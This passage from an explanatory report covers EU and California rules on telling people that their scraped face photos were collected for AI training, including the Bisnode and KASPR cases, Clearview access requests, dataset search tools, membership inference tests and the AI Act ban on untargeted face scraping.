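- the categories of data, who will receive them and whether they will leave the EU;
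- how long it will keep them;
- her rights to see, correct, delete or restrict the data, to object, and to complain to a regulator;
- the source of the data, and whether that source was public;
- any automated decisions it makes about her.

The source is probably the most useful item in the notice for someone whose face is in a dataset. If the notice names the Flickr album, Ana can ask her friend to take it down, which at least prevents later scrapers from collecting the photos there.

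The controller must send the notice within a reasonable period, and within a month at most. If it plans to pass the data on, it must send the notice by the first time it does so. According to the National Law Review, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies the one-month limit in every case. A laboratory that scraped faces on 1 March and put them online on 10 March would have to send every notice by 10 March. This deadline is tight for face researchers, who have usually collected pictures to publish them.

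Later users of the data must also notify Ana, because they did not get it from her either. Harvey traced the dataset DiveFace to MegaFace, which came from Flickr through Yahoo's list. If the GDPR covered everyone involved, a person in DiveFace could expect at least three notices. A controller that wants to use the data for a new purpose must also tell the people in it beforehand, as when a company turns an academic benchmark into training material for a product.

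### When a controller need not write to everyone

None of this happens on anything like that scale, and the main legal reason is Article 14(5)(b). It lifts the duty where telling people "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort", or where it would seriously impair the aims of the processing. The risk that too many people would object is a poor argument for the second exception, since the notice exists partly so that people can object.

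The article mentions archives, research and statistics "in particular", so commercial developers may also rely on the exemption. But the EDPB, in its draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI, warns that controllers outside those fields should not do so routinely. Controllers have to weigh the effort of telling people against the effect on people of not being told, considering three factors from Recital 62: the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards adopted. They do this for the dataset as a whole and do not have to repeat it for every item. In the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, Article 13 itself now lists the same factors for researchers who reuse data they collected directly from people.

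A company that scrapes a hundred million faces has far more people to notify than one that scrapes a thousand, but if it doesn't notify them, far more people are left unable to object. In practice, size tends to help the company. This is an uncomfortable feature of the test, because it gives the least selective collectors the best excuse for not telling people.

Even when the exemption applies, the controller must publish the information it would otherwise have sent, usually on its website, and protect people's rights in other ways. The EDPB expects the published notice to identify the sources precisely, state whether they were public and, for scraped data, describe the crawler (the program that fetched the pages). If listing every source would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, the controller should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why.

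Providing some of the most useful details is only good practice. Where possible, the EDPB wants controllers to publish a searchable list of the domain names and web addresses of the pages they scraped, with the date or period of collection. A developer that obtained a ready-made dataset should also say how to contact the supplier, preferably with a link and a plain explanation of how the supplier collected the data. The CNIL gives similar advice and suggests wording, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. Other possible safeguards include publishing the data protection impact assessment, pseudonymising the data and storing them for less time.

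A searchable list of web addresses would help Ana most, because she could enter the address of her friend's album and see whether it was collected. But other scrapers could use a public file with millions of links to portraits to find those photographs. A search box that checks one address at a time would avoid most of this problem.

In one of the EDPB's two examples of the exemption, a developer collects a very large amount of data from social media pages and discussion forums, going back 20 years. The data contain no direct identifiers, and the developer excludes pages on which people are directly identifiable. The data may concern millions of people, and the developer has no means of contacting them. Individual notice would take disproportionate effort, so a clear public notice is enough.

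In the other example, a developer adapts a language model using a closed group's discussions from the past two years. The developer has the full names, email addresses and participant numbers of the group's 5,000 members, so it must tell each of them that it collected their data.

The answers are easy to accept because size, age and contact details all support the answer in each example. Poland's regulator decided a harder case in 2019, involving a collection of data on millions of people whose addresses the controller held.

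### Bisnode and KASPR

Bisnode, a business information company, copied data about sole traders, company directors and shareholders from Polish public registers and sold reports based on that data. It emailed a notice to the 682,439 people whose email addresses it held and posted one on its website for everyone else.

*Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019) by UODO, the Polish data protection authority, records that the company Bisnode never contacted 6,671,368 people. Bisnode had only a mobile number for 181,142 of them and only a postal address for the other 6,490,226. It argued that registered letters would cost more than PLN 33.7 million, or PLN 5.20 each, compared with its 2018 revenue of PLN 34.8 million, and said that it might have to leave Poland.

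UODO rejected Bisnode's argument about cost. It found that the GDPR does not require registered post, as long as the controller can prove that it told people, and that a company whose business is selling personal data must budget for handling them lawfully. UODO treated Bisnode's cost calculation as evidence that the breach was deliberate, because the company had emailed people when this cost almost nothing and so knew that it should contact people directly. By September 2018, 12,630 people had used their rights over the data, and UODO considered that people who did not know about the processing could not do the same.

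Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode PLN 943,470, about €220,000, and gave it three months to inform the people it had not yet notified. The fine was roughly a thirty-sixth of the estimated postage for notifying them. Without the order, breaking the law would have been much cheaper than complying.

An analysis published by IAPP estimated that ordinary letters would still have cost 70 to 80% as much as registered ones, and criticised UODO for barely explaining why this cost was proportionate. The criticism is fair, because spending well over half a year's revenue on letters is a disproportionate effort in the everyday sense of the words, and UODO mostly answered by pointing to the company's line of business.

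The courts nevertheless upheld the core of the decision. According to UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023), a Warsaw court agreed that Bisnode had to inform people who were still trading or had suspended their business. The court annulled the order for former traders because Bisnode said it lacked up-to-date addresses for them, and it told UODO to first examine whether the company could lawfully process data about them that might be out of date. It also annulled the fine, since the amount depended on how many people were affected.

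Bisnode appealed, and in September 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court dismissed the appeal. It held that the exception for disproportionate effort must be read narrowly and is meant mainly for public purposes such as research, statistics and archives. UODO then had to reconsider its decision on the former traders and the amount of the fine.

The part of the case most relevant to faces concerns the people UODO did not require the company to inform. Directors and shareholders appear in the registers without an address or telephone number. UODO accepted that searching for these details elsewhere could take disproportionate effort, as a Polish court had suggested in a similar case in 2013. The duty to inform them was therefore much weaker than the strict duty to inform people the company already had a way to reach.

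In the French case, the CNIL faulted KASPR for notifying people late and in the wrong language. KASPR sold a browser extension that showed customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts, scraped from LinkedIn and other websites. According to CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024), the company began informing people only in 2022, four years after it introduced the extension, and did so by an email in English. The CNIL considered an email in English neither transparent nor comprehensible to the recipients.

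KASPR had no good argument that it could not reach people, because it sold contact details. In December 2024 the CNIL fined it €240,000 for breaching its duty to inform them and for other breaches, including collecting details that users had hidden from the general public. The CNIL also ordered the company to delete the hidden details or, if it could not separate them from the rest, to tell everyone concerned within three months and use the data for nothing else in the meantime. Each day of delay could cost KASPR €10,000.

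KASPR chose to delete its database and stop collecting from LinkedIn, according to CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026). It also now provides its notices in every official EU language. The order did more for people than the fine, which came to less than a fifth of a cent per contact.

Neither case involved photographs or AI training. Systematic checks on this duty are recent. In March 2026 the EDPB announced that 25 authorities would examine how organisations meet their transparency duties that year (EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026)). They planned to compare findings in the second half of the year and then write a joint report, which does not seem to have come out by early December. A delay would be normal, since the report on the 2025 topic, the right to erasure, also came out the following year. The authorities chose their own targets. Brandenburg's is concentrating on recruitment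 agencies, and the announcement does not single out scrapers or AI developers.

### A face dataset with names

Suppose a company built a dataset like MS-Celeb-1M today, under the GDPR, with the pictures, names and professions of 100,000 people. The EDPB's guidelines cover only generative AI, but Article 14 applies to any use of the pictures, so the same test is a reasonable guide.

This dataset falls between the two examples. The company knows who everyone is, as with the group of 5,000, but it has no email addresses. At five minutes per person, finding addresses for 100,000 people would take about 8,300 hours, or nearly five years for one full-time employee. Software could do much of this. A famous actor has an agent and a professor has a university page, but someone who had one small film part in 1998 may have only a common name to search for. A notice sent to the wrong person with that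 name would do more harm than good.

A large technology company would struggle to argue that telling people individually is disproportionate, especially if it planned to publish the pictures. It would have a better case with people it could not trace, much as UODO distinguished sole traders with an address from directors without one. The EDPB asks for an assessment of the dataset as a whole, but it contrasts this with "every single piece of personal data", which leaves room to treat large groups differently. Two academics with no budget could more plausibly rely on a public notice, particularly as the exemption mentions research.

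### A face dataset without names

MegaFace 2 is closer to Ana's situation. Its makers had folders of faces from Flickr accounts, with no labels identifying the people in them. Anyone repeating the project today would have to identify Ana before they could write to her.

To find out who Ana is, the controller would compare the template computed from her pictures with the templates of people whose names it knows, using a very large collection of labelled portraits or a commercial face search service. Once it had a name, it would look for an address. Article 9 restricts this kind of matching, so the controller would run into the prohibition just by trying to tell Ana that it had her picture.

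It would also make mistakes, since a search among 100 million strangers can easily return a hundred wrong people. If the controller wrote to all of them, it would tell strangers about Ana's holiday. If it picked the closest match, it might still get the wrong person. A project that did this for all 672,057 supposed people in MegaFace 2 would create a file linking faces to names, which is much more dangerous than the folders it started with. A developer of image generators would have more work to do, since it may never have computed anyone's face template.

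Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purpose does not require it to identify someone need not obtain or process extra information merely to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person, it must tell them so where possible. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access, correction and erasure, then do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Recital 57 adds that the controller should not refuse such information.

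Article 14 is not on that list, so the controller still owes a notice. Because the controller has no lawful and reliable way of reaching Ana, it can rely on the exemption and publish the notice instead. The right to object, in Article 21, is not on the list either, so Ana keeps it. However, Article 12(2) allows the controller to refuse a request under Articles 15 to 22, including an objection, if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person making it.

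This arrangement puts the burden on Ana, who has to guess that a dataset exists, find the website of an organisation she may never have heard of, and then show that she is in the dataset. If she does not know which picture the organisation took, the obvious thing to send is a photograph of her face, which it would have to turn into a template and compare with its files. She would be giving the organisation more biometric data to find out whether it already had some. She could avoid this by sending the address of the original picture, but only if she knew the picture was online. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, a law firm's note on the draft, concludes that the EDPB has not resolved the basic tension between training on this scale and protections designed for individuals.

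Messaging the account holders would be an easy partial remedy. The Flickr list contained usernames, and the MegaFace 2 team sorted its faces by account, so a team repeating the work could message each account without any face matching. Harvey counts 48,383 Flickr users behind the finished set, so this would take about 48,000 messages, roughly one for every fourteen supposed people. Ana would not get a message, but her friend would, and might tell her. Article 14 does not strictly require this, as the friend is not the person in the picture, but it would still be a sensible safeguard for a controller to offer if it does not write to Ana.

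A recognition developer may not be able to rely on Article 11. It is likely to argue that sorting faces into folders does not identify anyone, so its work falls outside Article 9 and within Article 11. If a regulator decides that sorting counts as unique identification, the developer will find it harder to defend the claim that its purpose needs no identification. It would still lack Ana's name and address, so it probably would not send her a letter, but it could no longer refuse her other requests so easily.

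The operator of a facial recognition database cannot make this argument, because it sells a service that identifies people. Several European regulators have found that Clearview AI failed to tell people enough.

### Summaries for the general public

Since 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose AI models, including those released under open licences, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a form for these summaries, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025 need a summary straight away, and older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). The Commission has been able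 to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

Large image generators can count as general-purpose models, whose developers must publish a summary of the training data. A face recognition model does not count because it does only one job, so its developer does not have to publish a summary. LAION, which publishes lists of pictures for others to train on, does not have to publish one for those lists either, because a dataset is not a model.

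An invented example shows how much Ana could learn. A company trained an image generator on Re-LAION-5B and on pictures its own crawler gathered, and it filled in the form correctly.

The opening part of the summary would give Ana the names of the provider and the model, the kinds of data used and their approximate amount. The number of images is given as a broad range, so she might read that the company used more than a billion. The company would then have to name Re-LAION-5B as a source and link to it, because the form asks for the large public datasets individually. This is the most useful line for Ana because the dataset is a list of web addresses and captions, which she could search for her friend's blog if she can get a copy and has the skills to search billions of rows.

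Ana would learn less about the company's own scraping. The form covers the crawler's name and behaviour, the period of collection, a description of the sites visited and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer. Flickr would probably be listed, so she would know that the company had taken something from it, but not whether it had taken her friend's album. A friend's personal travel blog would almost certainly be too small to appear.

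The last part deals with copyright objections and the removal of illegal content. The form has no field for whether the pictures show recognisable people or whether the company detected, blurred or measured faces. So Ana could read the whole summary without learning whether the company had a photograph of her or what it did with faces. The form was designed largely for copyright holders, and a list of domains is much more useful to a newspaper or a picture agency than to a person in the background of a photograph.

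A GDPR notice that followed the EDPB's good practice would be more useful than the AI Act summary to someone whose images were collected, because it would list individual web pages. The two duties are separate, so publishing the summary does not satisfy Article 14 of the GDPR.

California takes a similar approach in AB 2013, a law passed in 2024 that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who offer generative AI to people in California, including systems released since the start of 2022, so it also leaves out face recognition. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed it, and how they cleaned it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing in part that it exposes trade secrets.

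Unlike the European form, AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. But it uses the definition in California's consumer privacy law, which excludes much publicly available information. Publicly available information includes what people have made public themselves. It can also include what they shared with someone who then published it, if they did not restrict the audience, and Ana's friend's open album could well qualify. Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge does not count as publicly available, so a developer that computed face templates from the album to tell people apart would have difficulty stating that its dataset contains no personal information. A developer that only copied the pictures might be able to state this, even with millions of recognisable faces in its collection.

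## How a person can find out, and how well each way works

Few collectors send notices, so Ana would normally have to find out for herself. She can ask an organisation what it holds about her, search published datasets, look for her face on the web, or test a finished model for signs that it learned from her pictures. Testing a model is the least reliable of the four for one person.

### Asking the organisation

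Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can email a controller to ask whether it is processing their personal data. If it is, the controller must send them a copy of the data and much of the information that an Article 14 notice would contain. The controller normally has one month to answer, but can take two more if the request is complex. It may ask for further information if it reasonably doubts the person's identity.

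The best-documented request about scraped faces came from Matthias Marx, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. On 20 January 2020, two days after the New York Times revealed what Clearview AI was doing, he sent the company an access request with a photo of himself. *Clearview AI and the GDPR* (Marx, 2020) reports that Clearview replied nine days later, asking for a clear photo and a government-issued ID to guard against fraudulent requests. Marx did not respond. According to EDRi, Clearview sent him search results based on his photo anyway on 18 February and said it had deleted the photo.

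The exchange took 29 days, and Clearview evidently did not need the ID to run the search. It could answer easily because it ran the same kind of search for Marx that it runs for paying customers.

Marx then complained to the Hamburg data protection authority, which took most of a year to reach a view. In a letter that noyb (2021) published, the authority found that the "hash value" Clearview had extracted from his face (the face template) was biometric data under the GDPR. None of the exceptions in Article 9 applied, and Marx had not consented. The authority asked Clearview to delete the hash value by 12 February 2021 and confirm the deletion.

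Marx had also wanted Clearview to delete his photographs, but the authority dealt only with the hash value, according to noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered*. The order covered only Marx and not other Europeans in the database, Biometric Update reported. The complaint was still open in February 2022, when noyb agreed with the authority to wait for further evidence, according to noyb's log of the case. noyb expected a decision by the end of that year.

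Marina Zacharopoulou made a similar request in Greece in March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. She and the digital rights group Homo Digitalis later complained to the Greek regulator. The regulator found that Clearview had broken Article 15, among other provisions, according to Vlačihová's table of European decisions in *60 miliard tváří*. Vlačihová adds that Clearview has never appointed a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires, which makes it harder for regulators to deliver letters to the company. Clearview's database held about 3 billion images when the Hamburg authority dealt with Marx's complaint and more than 60 billion by May 2025, so a European who asks now is more likely to be in it.

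An access request works much less well against someone who collects pictures for training. LAION publishes only links, so it would have nothing to compare a photo of Ana with unless it downloaded the pictures and measured every face in them. She would do better to ask about her friend's album or about captions containing her name. The maker of a face recognition training set has the faces, but it may rely on Article 11 and reply that it cannot tell which folder is hers.

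A company may also have deleted its copies after training. It could then truthfully answer that it holds no pictures of Ana, although it trained its model on one. She might learn more by asking specifically about past collection and its sources, but the company may have kept no record that mentions her.

### Searching published datasets

A person can search a published dataset without contacting the company. The best-known tool for faces is Exposing.ai, which Harvey launched in January 2021 with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group. It covers pictures from Flickr. A visitor enters a Flickr username, account number, photo address or hashtag, and the site looks for the same text in the records of face datasets. According to the site's *FAQ*, it shows only exact matches and does not use face recognition.

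Ana has no Flickr account, but she could enter her friend's username. If the friend's pictures were in a dataset, she could look through the results for her own face. She could also try the hashtag of a wedding or conference where somebody photographed her. If she doesn't know who posted the pictures, she has little to search with.

According to its *About* page, Exposing.ai covers dozens of datasets, but only those that were public, included Flickr pictures and came with metadata. It has part of the records for one of them, IBM's Diversity in Faces. Narcity's 2021 article *This Website Can Tell You If Your Pics Are Training Facial Recognition* gave a smaller figure of six datasets, with 3,630,582 photos. Exposing.ai cannot find faces from news sites, film databases or private collections. The site was still online in August 2026, but its search engine may no longer work.

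A match on Exposing.ai means that the photo was in the version of the dataset that the site lists. It does not prove that a particular company trained on the photo, since developers often remove pictures before training. A blank result is weaker evidence, because the site loads pictures directly from Flickr and cannot show one that the friend has since deleted or made private, even if researchers still have copies.

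Harvey had first tried face search, with a tool at a 2017 exhibition in London that let visitors search the MegaFace 2 collection using their own faces. About 15,000 people used it and two reported finding themselves, according to *MegaPixels*. The software may have missed some visitors who were in the collection, since the Flickr pictures were three to thirteen years old by then and people's faces change. Harvey also found that face search mostly returns people who look similar, such as others wearing glasses, and that it works worse for people who are not white or not male. He eventually replaced it with search by username and photo address. NBC News made a smaller tool of this kind for checking a Flickr username against IBM's dataset, and the maker of FFHQ provided one for checking a Flickr photo.

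For general image collections, the main tool was Have I Been Trained, which the company Spawning opened in 2022 to search LAION-5B. Visitors could type words or upload a picture to see similar pictures from the dataset. Ben Werdmuller, a technology blogger, uploaded a picture of his face and found pictures of himself and some of his friends (Werdmuller (2022), in *Have I Been Trained?*).

The site also showed an artist known as Lapine photographs that her doctor had taken for her medical file. According to Biometric Update, she had signed a form that limited their use to that file, and the surgeon who took them had died in 2018. How the pictures got onto the web is unclear. Ars Technica confirmed that they were in LAION-5B and found thousands of similar patient photos there. An access request would probably not have uncovered this, because Lapine had no reason to suspect that the pictures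 were online. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* notes that her name was not attached to them, so nobody could get an image generator to draw her just by entering her name.

Have I Been Trained may not be running now. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an undated catalogue entry, describes the site as under maintenance, and the last update it lists is a feature called Face Reveal, launched on 14 September 2025. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the site has been unavailable for at least part of the time since then. When it worked, it covered only datasets that anyone could download, as Fernández explains in *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*, and most companies do not publish theirs.

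A newer tool, *Reclaim Visibility*, turns a picture into a perceptual hash, a short code that stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It does this in the visitor's browser, so the picture never leaves their computer. It then searches for the code among more than 700 million hashes from LAION, DataComp and COYO, another collection of captioned web images. Ana could use it if her friend sent her the original holiday picture. It would not find other pictures of her, because the code describes one image, not her face. LAION-5B alone had 5.85 billion entries, so the index can cover no more than about an eighth of it, and a picture the tool doesn't find could easily be among the entries it doesn't cover.

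### Searching the web for a face

Ana may not know which pictures of her are online. A face search engine such as PimEyes could help her find them. Vlačihová groups PimEyes with Clearview AI because both can identify people from a single photograph, but PimEyes is open to the public, while Clearview sells to police forces and government agencies.

Ana would upload a photo of her face and get back the closest matches, with links to the pages where they appear. She would have to check each match, because some would show strangers who look like her.

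The results show what was on the web when the search engine last crawled it, not what a developer used in training. Suppose her friend took the album down in 2018. PimEyes would probably find nothing, although the pictures might still be in copies of MegaFace 2. Or suppose PimEyes finds a picture of her from last summer on a running club's website. That picture is too recent for any of the older datasets, and a newer scraper may have missed it or skipped the site.

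She does get the address of each picture. She can use it in an access request, look for it in a published list such as Re-LAION-5B, or ask the website to remove the picture. But to get the address, she has to give a face search company an image of her face. Someone who mainly objects to strangers measuring their face may reasonably decide against this.

### Testing the model

If Ana cannot see the training data, she could try testing the model. A model often performs slightly better on pictures from its training data than on similar pictures that were not in it. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a particular picture was in the training data.

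The tester gives the model some pictures that were in the training data and some that were not, and records a score for each, such as the size of the model's error. The tester then sets a threshold between the two groups and checks which side of it the disputed picture's score falls on. The true positive rate is the share of included pictures that the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures that it wrongly flags. Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen included picture as more likely to have been included than a randomly chosen picture that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 is perfect.

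An outsider rarely has known examples to set the threshold with, and anyone who had the training set could look Ana up in it. Researchers sometimes get around this by training substitute models on data they control and assuming the real model behaves the same way.

The basic test checks whether a single photograph was in the training set. To check for a person, the tester uses several pictures of them, which need not be the ones in the set. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that this is possible because the tests detect groups of similar examples that the model has memorised, rather than individual ones. This helps Ana, who may not know which picture the developer took, but it also means that a positive result for one photo does not prove that this photo was in the set.

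### Tests on face recognition models

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) was the first study of whether a face recognition model identifies people better if it was trained on them. Dulhanty and Wong tested a leading open-source model trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, which has about 5.2 million images of 93,431 people. They matched names against VGGFace2, another set of celebrity faces, and found 5,902 people who appeared in the training data and 3,229 who did not. From each group they chose 500 men and 500 women at random, with 50 pictures of each person.

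Each search used one picture of a person to look for another picture of the same person, hidden among about a million pictures of strangers from MegaFace. Each person had 50 pictures, and every picture was hidden in turn and searched for with each of the other 49. That made 2.45 million searches for each group.

| Group | Correct picture ranked first | Correct picture in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
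| People in the training data | 79.71% | 90.82% |
| People not in the training data | 75.73% | 86.58% |

The difference in first-place matches was much larger for women (80.93% against 74.17%) than for men (78.50% against 77.30%). The result matters for privacy because training on people without their consent made them somewhat easier to find. But it doesn't give Ana a useful test, because a model could easily find her without having trained on her, as it did in three quarters of the searches for people it hadn't trained on. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since people missing from MS-Celeb-1M may be less famous, for example, and have pictures of different quality.

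In the largest recent study, *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 models on parts of WebFace4M, a set of 4 million images of 205,990 people. They varied the number of people, the length of training, the size of the network and the training method. Training pulls the templates of a person's pictures together, so people in the training data should have tighter clusters than people who were not. The study used four measures of how tightly each person's templates clustered. The simplest is the average cosine similarity between every pair of pictures. If three pictures of Ana gave scores of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, the average would be 0.79.

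A fair test also needs people outside the training set who resemble those in it, so the researchers kept some people in WebFace4M out of training. After the longest training, and with all four measures combined, the test was almost perfect for models trained on 1,000 or 10,000 people, but the AUC fell to between 0.85 and 0.92 with 50,000 people and between 0.68 and 0.80 with 100,000. The number of people in training and the length of training affected the results far more than the size of the network or the training method.

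This is discouraging for someone testing a commercial model. WebFace42M has two million people, and if the trend continues, the signal there would be even weaker. Öztürk and Marcel did not test at that scale, but they note that their measures capture only part of the information in the templates, so a better test may exist.

They did not report true and false positive rates. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 to 0.80 would mean correctly identifying roughly 5 to 13% of included people while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The real figures could be better or worse.

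The choice of photographs also affects the result. Profile shots and poor-quality pictures spread a person's templates out, whether or not the model trained on them. In this study, comparing insiders with outsiders photographed partly in profile raised the AUC by about as much as training did. If Ana sent blurry party pictures, the test would be more likely to indicate that she was not included. Five near-identical selfies would probably have the opposite effect.

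Tests that look inside the model can do better. Öztürk and Marcel cite work published in 2025 that used the activity of the network's internal layers to judge whether single face images had been used in training, with up to 90% accuracy on three models. An outsider would need the model's files, or the developer's help, to repeat this.

It is easier to find out which dataset a model was trained on than whether it was trained on a particular person. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 face recognition models, each on a different set of computer-generated faces. Their test needs only the templates that a model returns. For each candidate dataset, it measures how similar the templates of different people are to one another, because a model should be best at telling apart the people it was trained on. The test picked the right dataset for all 11 models.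 If this also worked on scraped datasets, Ana could find out which one a model was trained on and then search it for her picture. She would need a copy of the dataset, and the test would probably work less well on a model trained on several datasets.

The researchers also tried to work out which real photographs the makers of 11 sets of computer-generated faces had used, and were right for six. Answering "FFHQ" every time would have been right more often, because FFHQ was among the sources for seven of the sets.

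### Tests on image generators

Early work suggested that image generators could reveal people in their training data. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (2021) describes how Ryan Webster and colleagues at the University of Caen Normandy found that many supposedly invented faces closely resembled real people in the training data. Those generators produced only faces, whereas a modern generator is trained on billions of pictures of all kinds and retains much less of each one.

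*Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the strongest recent tests of whether a model trained on a particular picture. Diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, learn to predict the random noise that has been added to captioned pictures. Cha and colleagues add noise to the disputed picture and have the model predict that noise, first under the original caption and then under other captions. They check whether moving the first prediction slightly towards one of the others would reduce its error. The error should fall less if the model trained on the picture.

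If r is the error under the original caption and δ is the change in the prediction when the caption changes, the score is the dot product of r and δ divided by the length of δ. With predictions of only two numbers, r = (1, 0) and δ = (−3, 4) give −3 ÷ 5 = −0.6, so moving towards the other caption would reduce the error. With δ = (3, 4) the score is 0.6, so it would not. The test averages many such scores, and a higher average suggests that the picture was in the training data.

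One method for detecting training images was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available generator trained on LAION pictures, using 6,400 images from its training data and 6,400 similar ones from outside it. The method identified 10.1% of the training images while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Its AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.602, the highest of the eight methods compared.

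The test worked far better on Stable Diffusion models that had been trained further on small collections, a step known as fine-tuning. In the best case it caught 71.9% of the added images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that a model tends to memorise a small set added at the end, so studies that test only this case exaggerate how well the method works on the billions of pictures used earlier. They also warn that if the images used for comparison, which the model was not trained on, come from a different kind of collection, the test may only detect the difference between the collections.

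Ana's chances of finding out therefore depend on how the developer used her picture. If a portrait app fine-tuned its generator on a few thousand customers' selfies, a test has a reasonable chance of detecting them, but it probably won't detect her beach photo if that was one of billions in the original training data.

She would also need the right access. The test by Cha and colleagues requires the caption and the model's intermediate predictions, which a commercial service does not normally reveal. The method by Qi and colleagues uses only prompts. It rewrites the caption in many ways, generates pictures and checks how closely the best ones resemble the original. When Cha and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it caught 11.2% of training images at a 5% false positive rate, slightly more than their own test, but had a worse AUC. Neither group tested faces specifically.

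### What a positive result is worth

Even a test with a low false positive rate can mislead if very few of the people who take it were in the training data. Suppose 100,000 people take a test that catches 10% of those in the data and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one in every 1,000 of them was in the data, the test would correctly flag about 10 people and wrongly flag about 999.

- 100 of them were in the training data, and the test catches 10.
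- 99,900 were not, and the test wrongly flags 999.
- Of 1,009 positive results, 10 are right, or about 1%.

If Ana tests positive, there is still about a 99% chance that the developer did not train on her. If the test wrongly flags only 0.1% of outsiders, false alarms fall to about 100 and a positive result is right about 9% of the time. The table applies the same one-in-1,000 assumption to the measured results for image generators.

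| Test | Included items caught | Others wrongly flagged | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Invented example, fewer false alarms | 10% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Cha and colleagues, original training data | 10.1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, original training data | 11.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Cha and colleagues, best fine-tuned case | 71.9% | 1% | 7% |

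If 1 in 1,000 of the people tested is in a training set, and a test misses 10% of those included and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a positive result is right less than 1% of the time.

The assumed one-in-1,000 chance of inclusion may be too high. WebFace42M includes about two million of the world's eight billion people, or one in 4,000, and most of them have some public profile. A negative result is nearly useless when the test misses 90% of the people included. In the invented example, it would lower Ana's chance of having been included only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

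A positive result is more likely to be correct if Ana already has good reason to suspect that her picture was used. Suppose she finds her friend's album in a public dataset, and the developer's training summary names that dataset but says the company filtered it. She might then put the chance that her picture was used at one in two. With the same 10% and 1% rates, a positive result would raise it to about 91%. A test is therefore most useful for confirming what a dataset search has already suggested, if Ana can find someone able to run it.

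A data protection authority can check more directly, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it order a controller to hand over information and give access to the personal data it holds, including the training set. A complaint that includes a dataset match and the picture's web address gives the authority something specific to look for.

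## The European ban on scraping faces into recognition databases

Under the GDPR, regulators have to weigh interests and check exceptions in each case, but the EU has banned one kind of collection outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or add to facial recognition databases through what the Act calls "untargeted scraping", meaning the indiscriminate collection of face pictures from websites or security camera (CCTV) footage. Nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service for that purpose or use it, however useful the database might be.

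The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not change the scraping ban in point (e) of Article 5, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) adds two other bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material.

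### The four conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the clause in paragraphs 222 to 238. The Commission approved the text in February 2025 and formally adopted it that July as C(2025) 5052; the paragraph numbers here are those of the February text. The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. According to the Commission, the ban applies only if four conditions hold at once:

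1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The aim is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. AI tools for untargeted scraping fill the database.
4. The images come from the internet or CCTV footage.

The ban applies to both the company that supplies a face-scraping tool and the customer that uses it. It covers free tools too, if the supplier provides them in the course of business, according to the definitions in *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Selling an ordinary web crawler remains legal, even though a buyer could use it to help build a face database.

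### What counts as a facial recognition database

The Commission defines a database as any collection of information specially organised so that a computer can search it and retrieve items quickly. It is a facial recognition database if it can compare a face in a picture or video frame with stored faces and indicate a likely match. Such a database may be temporary or spread over several places.

A database counts as a facial recognition database if someone can use it for recognition, even if it also has other purposes. Without this rule, an operator could call its collection a photo archive and start selling face searches later. An album of holiday pictures is not organised for searching by face, but storing a face template for each picture makes it searchable that way. Freely available software can do this quickly, so the distinction is fairly weak.

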